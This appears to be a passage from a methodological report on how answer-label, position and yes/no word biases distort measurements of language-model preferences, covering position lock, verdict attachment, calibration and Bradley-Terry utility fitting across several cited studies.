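Repeating a question at temperature 0 can't reveal how strong a preference is. In the earlier example, with a preference of 0.7 for x and a pull of 4.5 toward A, A is the more probable answer in both orders, so the model would return it every time. Sampling at temperature 1 can in principle recover the log-odds from how often B appears, but B is rare, making up 0.5% of answers when A stands for x and 2.2% when A stands for y.

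With 40 draws in each order, the probability of seeing no B at all is

0.995⁴⁰ × 0.978⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

With 40 draws in each order, all 80 answers are A about a third of the time, and the data show no sign of the preference. This happens 58% of the time with 20 draws in each order and 76% of the time with ten. With 40 draws, the two orders contain equal numbers of Bs about 40% of the time, including the times when there are none, and the difference points in the wrong direction about 9% of the time. The experiment therefore identifies the preferred outcome only about half the time.

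A count of zero also makes the estimated log-odds infinite. A common solution is to add 0.5 to each count. If the model never answers B in either order, both log-odds are log(40.5/0.5) = 4.4, and the estimated preference is zero. A single B changes the estimate to 0.56 if it occurs in the second order, or −0.56 if it occurs in the first.

The study would need about 470 draws in each order to bring the standard error down to half the size of the preference. Without the label pull, about 18 would be enough. Researchers should therefore report the counts for each order with an interval for d, and should not treat a wide interval around zero as evidence of indifference.

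### Position lock in nine models

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, studied what happens when researchers summarise such data as a single share. They gave nine models 18 Korean-language dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as loyalty and fairness or candour and care, and no rule settles the choice. The models answered with one letter. For each dilemma they collected 40 answers, half with the first value labelled A and half with it labelled B. This procedure, called counterbalancing, swaps labels and positions together.

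They measured how firmly a model chose with an index called extremity. If P is the share of answers favouring the first value in a dilemma, then

extremity = average of 2 × |P − 0.5| over the dilemmas

The index is 1 if a model always chooses the same value within each dilemma and 0 if every dilemma gets an even split. But a position lock also produces an even split. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 draws under each labelling. The first value therefore got 0 of 20 answers when it was A and 20 of 20 when it was B, so P was 0.5. A model that weighed the two values equally would get the same score.

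To detect this, Won and colleagues count a dilemma as locked if most answers have the same letter under both labellings. The position-lock fraction is the share of dilemmas that are locked.

| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
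| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.986, but Won and colleagues call this a structural consequence rather than a finding. A locked dilemma has a P near 0.5, so it adds almost nothing to extremity. Extremity can therefore be at most roughly one minus the lock fraction, which makes a strongly negative correlation likely in almost any set of models.

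Scoring the locked and unlocked dilemmas separately is more informative. Opus had an extremity of 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven. Sonnet had 0.09 on its locked dilemmas and 0.87 on the others. The low overall scores therefore average the scores for firm or moderately firm choices with those for dilemmas where the letter hardly changed.

Some locks occur by chance. If an indifferent model answers A or B at random, 20 draws give a majority for A with probability 0.412, a majority for B with the same probability, and a tie otherwise. The chance that the same letter wins under both labellings is 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, so an indifferent model would appear locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas. Chance would not readily explain DeepSeek's 18 locks or Opus's 11 (for Opus, p ≈ 0.017). Sonnet's nine could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12), and Won and colleagues leave Sonnet's case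 undecided.

More draws would raise this floor toward 0.5, because ties would become rarer and the majority rule treats 11 answers out of 20 the same as 20 out of 20. Won and colleagues also suggest testing the split of letters in each dilemma, which would distinguish a strong lock from a chance majority.

### How the access route changes the lock

The same model can be more or less locked depending on how a researcher accesses it. Won and colleagues first used Anthropic's subscription command-line client for the Claude models, then repeated the dilemmas through the API without reasoning, and finally through the API with reasoning at maximum effort. They had no result for DeepSeek without reasoning, because the model returned nothing when it had no reasoning budget.

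| Model | Lock fraction: client | API | API with reasoning | Extremity: client | API | API with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.00 | – | 0.22 | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

Opus's 0.39 is already close to the chance floor, so its clearest result is the fall from 0.61. Reasoning can't explain this fall, because it was off in both conditions. Models also don't always reason when reasoning is enabled. In the third condition, Opus reasoned on 17.6% of prompts and Sonnet on 83.1%. In a later test with English prompts, Claude Opus 5 was locked on at most one dilemma at every effort setting, including settings at which it never reasoned.

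The instructions a client adds are a more likely cause of the first change. When Won and colleagues added a general agent-style system prompt to the API calls, the share choosing the first value moved by an average of 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet. However, the added prompt didn't reproduce the choices made through the client, so it is still unknown why that client had its particular effect.

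Whether Opus refused also depended on the route. Through the API, it declined to give a single letter in 74 of 720 draws, often because the answer depended on the situation. It never refused through the client or with the added system prompt. A researcher who sees only letters from the client would miss these objections.

Software that extracts letters from replies can introduce the same error. In one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of its 40 replies. The original extraction rule took any A or B in the text, including those in refusals, which made the dilemma appear position-locked. When Won and colleagues accepted only replies that began with A or B, the dilemma no longer appeared locked. Researchers should keep the raw replies to check for this error.

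### Does a fixed letter mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret fixed letters very differently. They compared pairs from a set of 500 outcomes in 23 models, asking each prompt ten times at temperature 1 in most experiments. After pooling the answers from both orders, they fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

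P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model always answers A, each outcome gets 50% of the pooled answers, which is also the share the formula gives when the two means are equal. The design therefore treats a position lock as a tie.

They defend this in an appendix, "Order Effects: A Learned Strategy to Represent Indifference". In their example, GPT-4o chose A in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. They conclude that choosing A in both orders expresses indifference when the car and the money are worth about the same. They also report that averaging over both orders helps the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fit.

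A constant label pull would explain the example equally well. Suppose the pull toward A is 2, and the preference for money over the car is −3 at $1,000, 0.5 at $3,000 and 4 at $10,000. The model would then give the same letters that Mazeika and colleagues observed, even though it prefers the $3,000 to the car. Choosing the same letter in both orders shows only that the preference is weaker than the pull. The better predictions don't distinguish between the two explanations either, because averaging over both orders removes much of the effect of a label pull whether or not the model is using the letter to express indifference.

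Won and colleagues call a position lock an invalid reading because it measures an answer's position instead of a value. Their strongest evidence is that the choices became more concentrated when the lock weakened. If Opus had been indifferent on its locked dilemmas, changing the route should have left those choices near an even split, but its overall extremity rose from 0.34 to 0.66. But the new route may have changed the preferences as well as the pull toward a position, and they don't claim that it revealed the model's true values. Their evidence is good reason not to treat every lock as a tie, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o had a hidden preference between the car and the $3,000.

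A researcher can separate the explanations by fitting utilities to only the pairs on which the model chose the same outcome in both orders, then using those utilities to predict its preferences on the locked pairs. If the model is indifferent on the locked pairs, the predicted differences should be close to zero. Large predicted differences would mean that the model has preferences that the locks obscure. The test requires only the counts of chosen letters, kept separately for each order.

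With token probabilities, a researcher could also vary the amount of money in small steps and calculate d at each step. If the model is indifferent throughout the locked range, d should stay near zero, whereas a constant pull toward one letter would leave a preference that rises steadily with the amount. Showing that the fixed letter is a strategy for expressing indifference would also require b to be larger when the options are close in value than when they are far apart, because a constant b would produce locks on close pairs without any such strategy.

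## Yes, No and other labels that carry meaning

Swapping labels removes a model's lean toward the letter A because A can stand for either option. But "Yes", "agree" and "very important" are part of the answer itself, so a researcher can't swap Yes and No without changing the question.

A model that answers Yes to most questions of the form "Do you approve of this policy?" may actually approve of most of the policies, be biased toward the word "yes", or tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, in any answer format. These explanations predict different answers when the researcher reverses the question or uses letters to stand for Yes and No.

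| Source of the lean | "Do you approve?" | "Do you oppose?" | Letters in place of Yes and No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward the word "yes" | Yes | Yes | The lean disappears |
| Habit of agreeing | Yes | Yes | The model favours the letter for Yes on both questions |
| Real approval | Yes | No | The model favours the letter for Yes on the first question and the letter for No on the second |

### The same answer to opposite questions

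Cheung, Maier and Lieder drew attention to this problem for moral questions in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Huang (2026) reports in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that they found models too often gave the same answer when asked to judge a course of action in two opposite wordings. The effect was far larger than people's sensitivity to framing, and it was stable when the models answered again.

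Huang repeated the test on three newer models with reasoning switched off, using dilemmas from the same study. Each dilemma had two questions, one where Yes favours breaking a moral rule for the greater good and one where Yes favours keeping the rule. A consistent model answers Yes to one and No to the other. In 13 of the 20 pairs, Huang wrote one of the questions in the style of the originals.

| Model | Opposite answers, prompt ends "yes or no" | Opposite answers, prompt ends "no or yes" |
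|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 54% | 52% |

When the prompt ended "yes or no", whenever either Claude model answered a pair inconsistently, it said No to both questions. Changing the ending to "no or yes" made Haiku consistent on most dilemmas, so much of its apparent rejection of both courses of action came from the word order. The order made almost no difference to Luna, which was still inconsistent on nearly half of the pairs.

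### A lean toward No, or toward Yes?

Surveys of people usually show the reverse of these double refusals. Respondents tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which is called acquiescence bias, and one estimate from survey research puts the effect at around 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it on nine sets of questions about legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. A neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions required a Yes or No answer to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

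In English, all five models answered No to the plain and "agree" questions more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. The increase for the plain question ranged from 31% to 203%. Braun reports that No also became more common on the "disagree" question in four of the five models, and concludes that models lean toward the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

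The published counts don't support this conclusion for the "disagree" question. Answering No to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so a consistent model should answer No as often as it chose the first option, "Valid", in the neutral version. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times but answered No only 1,476 times, which is 31% less often. Braun reports a 17% rise because he compares the 1,476 with the 1,265 times the model chose the second option. All five models answered No less often than they chose the first option.

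The English results look different when "agree" and "disagree" are treated as a polarity pair. The last column averages the Yes rates for the two questions, and a model with no lean toward Yes or No should score 50%.

| Model | First option, neutral version | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Average Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | 60% |
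| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | 49% |

On this measure, four of the models lean toward Yes and GPT-4o is close to neutral. The same calculation gives 53% to 81% for the Polish questions and 43% to 67% for the German ones.

In English, both wordings moved answers away from the option that the neutral version listed first. The models may reject a statement more readily when a question proposes it. Or they may have favoured that option in the neutral version because it came first, an advantage it didn't have in the other versions. Braun kept the order fixed, so either explanation could be right. He also tested only legal texts, with one prompt for each version.

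### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

In a yes/no question, the answer word, its place in the prompt and the verdict it expresses all change together. To deal with this confusion, Huang designed prompts that vary the three separately and tested them on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models were run with different reasoning settings, making 23 configurations that answered about 1.35 million prompts.

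The prompts covered 20 established moral dilemmas, including sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and assisting a suicide. In each dilemma, one option follows cost-benefit reasoning and the other follows a moral rule. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

The first set of prompts asks whether the model approves of the cost-benefit course, then replaces "approve" with "oppose" and leaves the rest unchanged. Huang measures the pull as a difference in probability instead of log-odds, which is equivalent to

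contrast = P(Yes to "approve") + P(Yes to "oppose") − 1

The contrast is 0 for a consistent model, +1 for a model that always answers Yes to both, and −1 for one that always answers No to both. Repeating the questions with "no" printed before "yes" gives a second contrast. The pull toward the word is the same in both, while the pull toward a position reverses:

word pull = (contrast with "yes" first + contrast with "no" first) / 2

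position pull = (contrast with "yes" first − contrast with "no" first) / 2

Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 had a contrast of −0.91 with "yes" first, the largest in the study. This is the sum of a word pull of −0.70, toward "no", and a position pull of −0.21, toward the word printed last. With "no" first, the two pulls oppose each other and the contrast is only about −0.5. Using only one order would therefore give a very different estimate of the bias depending on the order chosen.

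The word pull still combines two things, because "yes" is both a particular word and the affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang had the models answer with a letter, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. The prompts varied the question, the meaning of the letters and the order of the answers independently, making eight forms. Averaging over the letters and orders cancels the pulls toward them. In log-odds, what remains in favour of the affirmative verdict is

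"approve": d + v

"oppose": −d + v

Here d is the preference for the cost-benefit course, and v is verdict attachment, the lean toward the affirmative verdict that remains after balancing words, letters and positions. Half the sum of the two lines is v, and half the difference is d. Reversing the question is needed to separate them, because swapping letters or positions doesn't change which answer is affirmative.

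### Where the bias was

The table shows three configurations without reasoning. Huang measures verdict attachment on the same −1 to +1 scale, so +0.42 means that the model gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time, averaged over the two opposite questions.

| Model | Contrast, "yes" first | Word pull | Position pull | Verdict attachment, A/B answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
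| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models strongly favored a word and a position, but had no clear attachment to either verdict, so their refusals to approve or oppose were mostly an effect of the format. Luna had almost no bias on the yes/no questions and the largest verdict attachment in the study (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58). The attachment appeared with all five pairs of labels that Huang crossed in this way, and at all three reasoning settings, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42. Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern, with attachments of +0.26 and +0.32 at its two settings and yes/no contrasts of +0.07 and +0.12.

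Luna's word pull of −0.03 is hard to reconcile with its verdict attachment of +0.42, because "yes" always expresses the affirmative verdict and the pull should therefore include the attachment. If the two effects add, Luna must also have a pull of about −0.45, toward the word "no", that cancels the attachment. Alternatively, the attachment may arise only when another label stands for the verdict. This second explanation better fits Luna's result on another pair of answer words, where its pull had the opposite sign to that of the Claude models.

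Either explanation limits how researchers can use a verdict attachment measured with letters. Subtracting it from Luna's yes/no answers would create a bias toward No where there was almost none.

A second test makes the size of Luna's attachment less certain. Exchanging "approve" for "oppose" reverses the question only if the model treats the two words as opposites, so Huang also ran the battery with the rewritten question pairs, in which each question proposes a different course of action. Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13 on the three label pairs compared, and all the intervals included zero. Its yes/no contrast moved further from zero, from −0.08 to −0.35. Sonnet 4.5's contrast hardly changed, from −0.91 to −0.96. Sonnet 4.5's pull toward "no" is therefore well supported, but most of Luna's attachment seems to depend on the words "approve" and "oppose".

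People don't always treat those words as opposites either. Someone who is neutral about a policy may truthfully answer No to both questions, and someone with mixed feelings may answer Yes to both. Huang acknowledges that forced yes/no answers can't fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency, but gives reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the word pull. The models nearly always chose a course of action when they answered in their own words. The word pull fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no". GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on almost as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5, yet its word pull was only −0.03.

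The largest estimates rest on incomplete data. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of four yes/no answers were complete, and its A/B results cover 11 dilemmas. All the intervals treat the dilemmas as the sample, so there are at most 18 independent cases, however many times a model answers. Huang's simulations suggest that the nominal 95% intervals cover the true value about 90% of the time on average. After a correction for testing many pulls, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one clear bias.

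### Why the pull shows most near a tie

Huang models how the effect of a pull depends on the strength of the preference, using two parameters fitted separately for the word and the position:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here p₊ is the probability of choosing the cost-benefit course when Yes stands for it, and p₋ is the probability when No stands for it. The function σ turns log-odds into probabilities. The model's preference, θ, comes from separate ratings, and m is the size of the pull in the same units as θ. The scale s is larger for more hesitant models. In log-odds, the formula is L = d + b, with d = θ/s and b = ±m/s.

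With invented values of 0.2 for both m and s, the two probabilities are 73% and 27% if the model is indifferent (θ = 0), and 99% and 95% if θ = 0.8. The pull is 1 in log-odds in both cases, but the two probabilities differ by 46 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

A low average bias can therefore mean that a model has little pull toward either word or that the test contained few close decisions. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and its fitted word pull was near zero. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three. Its average bias was also small, but its estimated pull toward "no" was about 1.2 in log-odds, enough to turn an even choice into a 77 to 23 split. This estimate is imprecise because so few of the dilemmas were close for Gemini.

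Huang tested the formula by predicting Haiku's average pulls on ten new dilemmas before looking at its yes/no answers. The predicted word pull was −0.44, and the observed pull was −0.49. The predicted position pull was −0.37 and the observed pull was −0.32, but reusing the average position pull from the original dilemmas would have been more accurate. The predictions for individual dilemmas were weak.

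### What reasoning changed

When models reasoned at length before answering, the largest contrasts moved toward zero, by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02 but had no clear effect on the word pull.

A smaller contrast doesn't always mean a smaller pull in log-odds. With reasoning, Haiku's fitted m for the word fell by 59%, but s fell by a similar proportion, so b = m/s went from −1.11 to −1.21. The bias affected fewer answers because Haiku became more decisive, but a slight enough preference would still be vulnerable to the same pull. For position, however, m/s fell by about half.

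More reasoning didn't always reduce bias. Luna's yes/no contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three reasoning settings, although its verdict attachment in the A/B format fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. GPT-5.4 mini's yes/no contrast rose from +0.01 to +0.19 with a little reasoning, then fell to +0.11 at the high setting.

The setting also poorly predicts how much a model reasons. On low effort, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning on 99.1% of prompts, and Luna used none on 60.5%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. Huang therefore recommends reporting both the setting and the number of reasoning tokens used.

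### Ratings and answers in the model's own words

Answers in another format can help show whether a lean is real. Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, using three wordings and two scales, each run in both directions. The preference θ is the difference between the two courses' ratings, so a habit of giving high ratings cancels out. The models also said in their own words what they would do, without labels, and two judge models recorded which course each reply favoured.

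Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and never assigned opposite choices to the same reply. Across the dilemmas, the free-text choices had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings, and agreed equally well with the yes/no answers after Huang balanced the questions to cancel the pulls.

This agreement is good evidence that the balanced answers measure a preference, but a correlation doesn't show where the zero point lies. A researcher who wants to know how many courses of action a model supports should also compare the direction of the answers on each dilemma.

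Gemini 3 Flash had a real lean toward the cost-benefit course, with an average θ of +0.55, while the other 22 configurations ranged from −0.11 to +0.32. On one dilemma it scored +0.99 when the leading models averaged −0.67. Huang checked about 20 raw responses on the three dilemmas where it differed most. Gemini rated the sacrificial course as acceptable whether high or low numbers meant "acceptable", and it also chose that course in free text. Its lean followed the content across formats, so a correction that forces the average preference to zero would remove a real preference.

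### Dividing a rating word by its usual probability

Rating words raise the same issue in value surveys. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compares language models with people who took the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. The method scores possible answers to each question, turns the scores into a probability distribution and averages it over several paraphrases. A Bayesian adjustment then corrects for bias toward particular answer words.

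A bias towards agreeing could distort a comparison with people. In one question, respondents say whether they would not like to have homosexuals as neighbours. Because the question is worded negatively, a model with this bias would appear intolerant. Johnson finds that the answers from PaLM, a 2022 Google model, were closest to those given in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those given in the Netherlands.

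An adjustment for word bias usually divides an answer's probability by the probability of the same words in neutral contexts, as contextual calibration does. Its effect depends on what makes the context neutral. Take invented numbers for a three-point scale:

| Answer | Neutral context | Family | Religion | Family, adjusted | Religion, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 50% | 60% | 40% | 44% | 24% |
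| Somewhat important | 30% | 30% | 30% | 37% | 30% |
| Not important | 20% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 45% |

Family remains more important than religion after the adjustment, but the most likely answer for religion changes from "very important" to "not important". Whether that change is right depends on where the 50% came from. If it reflects only how common the phrase "very important" is in ordinary text, the adjustment has removed a word bias. But if the neutral context asked about the importance of everyday things, the 50% may include a real tendency to find things important, and dividing by it would remove that tendency from every answer.

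Calibration can therefore preserve a genuine positive leaning only if that leaning is absent from the neutral contexts. A context unrelated to importance would preserve the leaning, but calibration may then fail to correct a bias toward "very important" that arises only when the model answers a survey.

Johnson places two versions of PaLM on the survey's cultural map, which arranges countries by their values. Each version appears three times, once from single prompts, once from sets of paraphrases, and once from paraphrases with the Bayesian adjustment. The map shows how much the adjustment changes the result, but not which position is correct. A model's leanings may differ from those of every country, so moving closer to a human population isn't evidence of a better correction.

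Reversing the survey question would be a more direct test. Johnson shows that PaLM is sensitive to wording by asking it how important religion is, how unimportant it is, and then how important or unimportant it is, with the two words in each order. A model that values religion should give a high rating for the first wording and a low one for the second. High ratings for both would suggest that the model tends to endorse whichever word is in the question, and the researcher could correct for that habit without relying on a neutral context. This test has the same weakness as "approve" and "oppose", since "not very unimportant" may not mean exactly the same as "very important".

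### The prior as a nuisance and as a finding

Most calibration research treats an answer-label prior as a nuisance. The case for removing it is strongest when the label is only a way to record something else. For example, a researcher who wants to know which of two policies a model prefers is not interested in how often the model writes "no". The prior also varies with wording and order, so two studies of the same model could disagree for reasons unrelated to its values.

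Hasan and colleagues argue that a fixed lean toward Yes or No should be reported even if calibration could remove it, because it shows that the model isn't following the logic of the question. They measure a model's accuracy separately on questions where Yes is correct and questions where No is correct, and use the lower of the two as its summary score. A model that always answers Yes scores zero, although it gets half of a balanced test right. Only nine of their 29 models scored above chance. Correcting the answers before scoring them would hide how the models behave when someone simply asks the question.

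This also matters outside tests of logic. If a company uses a model to approve or reject posts, the model's raw answers determine what people see. A bias toward Yes lets more posts through, whether it comes from the word itself, a tendency to agree or a permissive outlook. An auditor needs to know how large that bias is, and correcting for it in the audit but not in the system would make the system look safer than it is.

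The disagreement is largely about what a study claims to measure. Raw answers describe a model's behaviour in a particular format, while corrected answers are meant to describe a preference that would carry over to other formats. A paper that reports both lets readers see how much of the result depends on the correction. The argument for reporting the prior doesn't justify calling it a preference, though. If a model answers No to both "approve" and "oppose", its behaviour is consistent, but that doesn't show that it rejects the policy.

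### When removal is justified, doubtful or wrong

Removing a lean is justified when it stays with the label after the label's meaning changes. For letters, swapping the labels is enough to test this. For words, the lean should persist when the question is reversed in more than one way, and it should weaken when letters replace the words. Sonnet 4.5's pull toward "no" meets these conditions. It appeared both when "approve" and "oppose" were exchanged and when the questions were rewritten, and the model showed no clear lean toward the negative verdict when it answered with letters. Balancing opposite questions would remove this pull.

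The correction is doubtful when the estimate depends on an assumption about meaning that the study hasn't tested. For example, Luna's verdict attachment was +0.42 with one way of reversing the question and close to zero with another. Similarly, a No to "Do you approve of N/A?" may be a sensible answer to an empty question. In such cases, a researcher should report the results with and without the correction and rely only on conclusions that hold in both.

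Removing the lean is wrong when the correction assumes the answer to the question under study. Subtracting the average over a list of mostly harmless acts makes real approval look like disapproval, as in the ten-question example. The same correction would erase Gemini 3 Flash's lean toward cost-benefit reasoning, which also appears in its ratings and free-text answers. Removing the lean is also wrong when the study is about the raw answers, as in an audit of how many posts a moderation model approves.

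## Effects on fitted utilities and coherence scores

Studies of model preferences often combine hundreds of A/B choices into one utility for each outcome, then use these utilities to judge whether the model's values are coherent. A model's pull toward one answer label affects both steps. Depending on how the researcher orders the options, the same pull can make an indifferent model appear to have a perfect ranking or contradictory preferences.

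### From pairwise choices to one scale

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each outcome x a utility u(x) and assumes that

P(x chosen over y) = exp u(x) / [exp u(x) + exp u(y)]

In log-odds, this means that the preference between two outcomes is the difference between their utilities:

d = u(x) − u(y)

The researcher looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between utilities matter, so the researcher also fixes a zero point, for example by making the utilities sum to zero. If one outcome wins every comparison, its best-fitting utility is infinite. A penalty on large values keeps the utility finite but partly determines how large it is. In such cases, *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models by their research ideas, treats only the order as meaningful.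 The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used works similarly.

The Bradley-Terry formula requires preference strengths to be additive. If a model prefers x to y by 1 and y to z by 0.5, it must prefer x to z by 1.5. The two main tests of this coherence are counting cycles and measuring goodness of fit. In a cycle, the model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, while Mazeika and colleagues report under 1% for the largest models they tested. Goodness of fit measures how well the fitted utilities predict the model's choices.

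### One pull, a ranking or a cycle

Take three outcomes, X, Y and Z, that a model values equally, and a pull of +1 toward the first label. The model chooses the first option 73% of the time in every pair. The results depend on how the researcher lists the pairs:

| Pairs as listed | Majority choices | Fitted utilities of X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| X–Y, X–Z, Y–Z | X over Y, X over Z, Y over Z | 0.68, 0, −0.68 |
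| X–Y, Y–Z, Z–X | X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X | 0, 0, 0 |
| Each pair in both orders | None, since every outcome gets 50% | 0, 0, 0 |

The first listing gives a perfect ranking, and the fitted utilities predict every majority choice. Only the sizes of the preferences look wrong, because the fit predicts 66% for neighbouring outcomes and 80% for X over Z, while the model gives 73% in all three pairs. The second listing gives a cycle. Balanced orders remove both patterns.

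The first listing is easy to produce by accident, because a program that pairs each item on a list with every later item always puts the earlier item first. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that option order changed models' choices, and therefore calculated transitivity separately for each half of its comparison matrix. If one half puts the earlier item first in every pair and the other puts it second, calculating them separately doesn't remove the bias. A constant bias toward the first option would make each half look perfectly transitive, but with opposite rankings.

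Randomising the order prevents a false ranking on average, but a strong pull can still create cycles if the researcher asks about each pair only once. Suppose X, Y and Z have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the pull towards the first option is 3. The pull exceeds every difference in utility, so the most probable answer is always the first option. Random orders then produce a cycle a quarter of the time, although the model's preferences are coherent.

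### Correct each answer first, or fit an order term

Researchers can correct the answers before fitting utilities. With a label swap, they fit utilities to half the difference in log-odds between the two forms of each pair. This allows the pull to differ between pairs but assumes it is the same in both forms of a pair. Other corrections require stronger assumptions. For example, *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) multiplies the odds of the first position by a single weight, chosen so that each position wins half the time, which assumes the pull is the same for all pairs.

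*What Proves You Wrong* fits utilities only to pairs that have the same winner in both orders, and reports the other pairs separately. The separate report shows which comparisons are unresolved. But the excluded pairs will mostly be close ones, so leaving them out can make differences in utility look larger and cycles look rarer than they are.

The other treatment is to estimate the utilities and the pull together. If x is the first option, labelled A, the model is

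L = u(x) − u(y) + b

This order term, b, combines the pull toward the letter with the pull toward the position. In the three-outcome example, the joint fit recovers b = 1 and equal utilities from either of the first two listings. For the cycle, adding the three log-odds cancels the utilities and leaves 3b = 3.

However, this calculation assumes that the preferences are coherent. A model with no label pull but a real cycle, preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X by 1 each, would give the same three answers. The fit would again estimate b = 1, and the cycle would be missed. Reversing the pairs distinguishes the two cases, because the preferred outcome then changes if the cause is a label pull but stays the same if the cycle is real. A study of coherence therefore needs to vary the order of outcomes within pairs, even if it fits an order term.

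The joint fit also assumes that b is the same for every pair. If b is +2 for half the pairs and −2 for the other half, unrelated to the utilities, then with balanced orders the fitted order term is zero even though every pair is biased. The fitted differences between similar outcomes also shrink to about 42% of their true size. If the bias is stronger in pairs that include certain outcomes, such as those with long descriptions, the shrinkage is uneven and can change the ranking. Swapping each pair and taking half the difference in log-odds avoids both errors.

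The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias depends on the task and is strongest when two responses are close in quality. The dependence on task suggests that b varies. The effect of closeness is weaker evidence for this, because even a constant b would reverse close choices more often than clear ones.

### What saturation does to the scale

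Averaging the probabilities from both orders, as many studies do, understates single preferences when the pull is strong, and it does the same to fitted utilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out the effect on a Bradley-Terry fit. Let p be the probability that a model chooses the first of two equally good options. For options that are nearly equal,

fitted difference ≈ true difference × 4p(1 − p)

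With p = 90%, the fit recovers only 36% of the true difference. Balancing the orders doesn't prevent this, because the fit uses the averaged probabilities.

Averaging also distorts the scale, because it shrinks larger differences proportionally less. With a pull of 3, it turns a true difference of 3 into about 1.1 and a true difference of 6 into about 3.7. Three outcomes with utilities of 6, 3 and 0 then appear to be 1.1 apart between neighbours, but 3.7 apart between the highest and lowest. The Bradley-Terry formula requires the two smaller differences to add up to the largest, so even a perfectly coherent model fits it poorly.

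*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports an example in which a model compared two texts in all four combinations of label and order, and gave one of them probabilities of 99.6%, 30.1%, 80.3% and 65.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 69%, whereas averaging the log-odds gives 84%. Neither figure is a safe measure of the preference, because the additive model fails for this pair. That text's average log-odds are about 3.5 when the option labelled 1 comes first, but about −0.1 when the option labelled 2 does. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also symmetrises the probabilities from the two orders before fitting, so similar problems can arise there.

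Liu and colleagues tested their formula on judgments released by an earlier study, in which judge models compared the quality of two responses. Their model multiplies the difference in quality by each judge's sensitivity and adds an order term for that judge. They estimated the order terms and quality scores on 594 questions, then fitted the sensitivities on 198 others, with and without the order terms. Sensitivity was higher with the order term for 14 of the 15 judges with usable results. Llama 4 Scout's, for example, rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The ratios between the two estimates closely matched the formula's predictions, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

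Across four datasets, adding the order term reduced prediction error (log loss) on new questions by 14% to 23%. On MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, matching the ranking from human votes.

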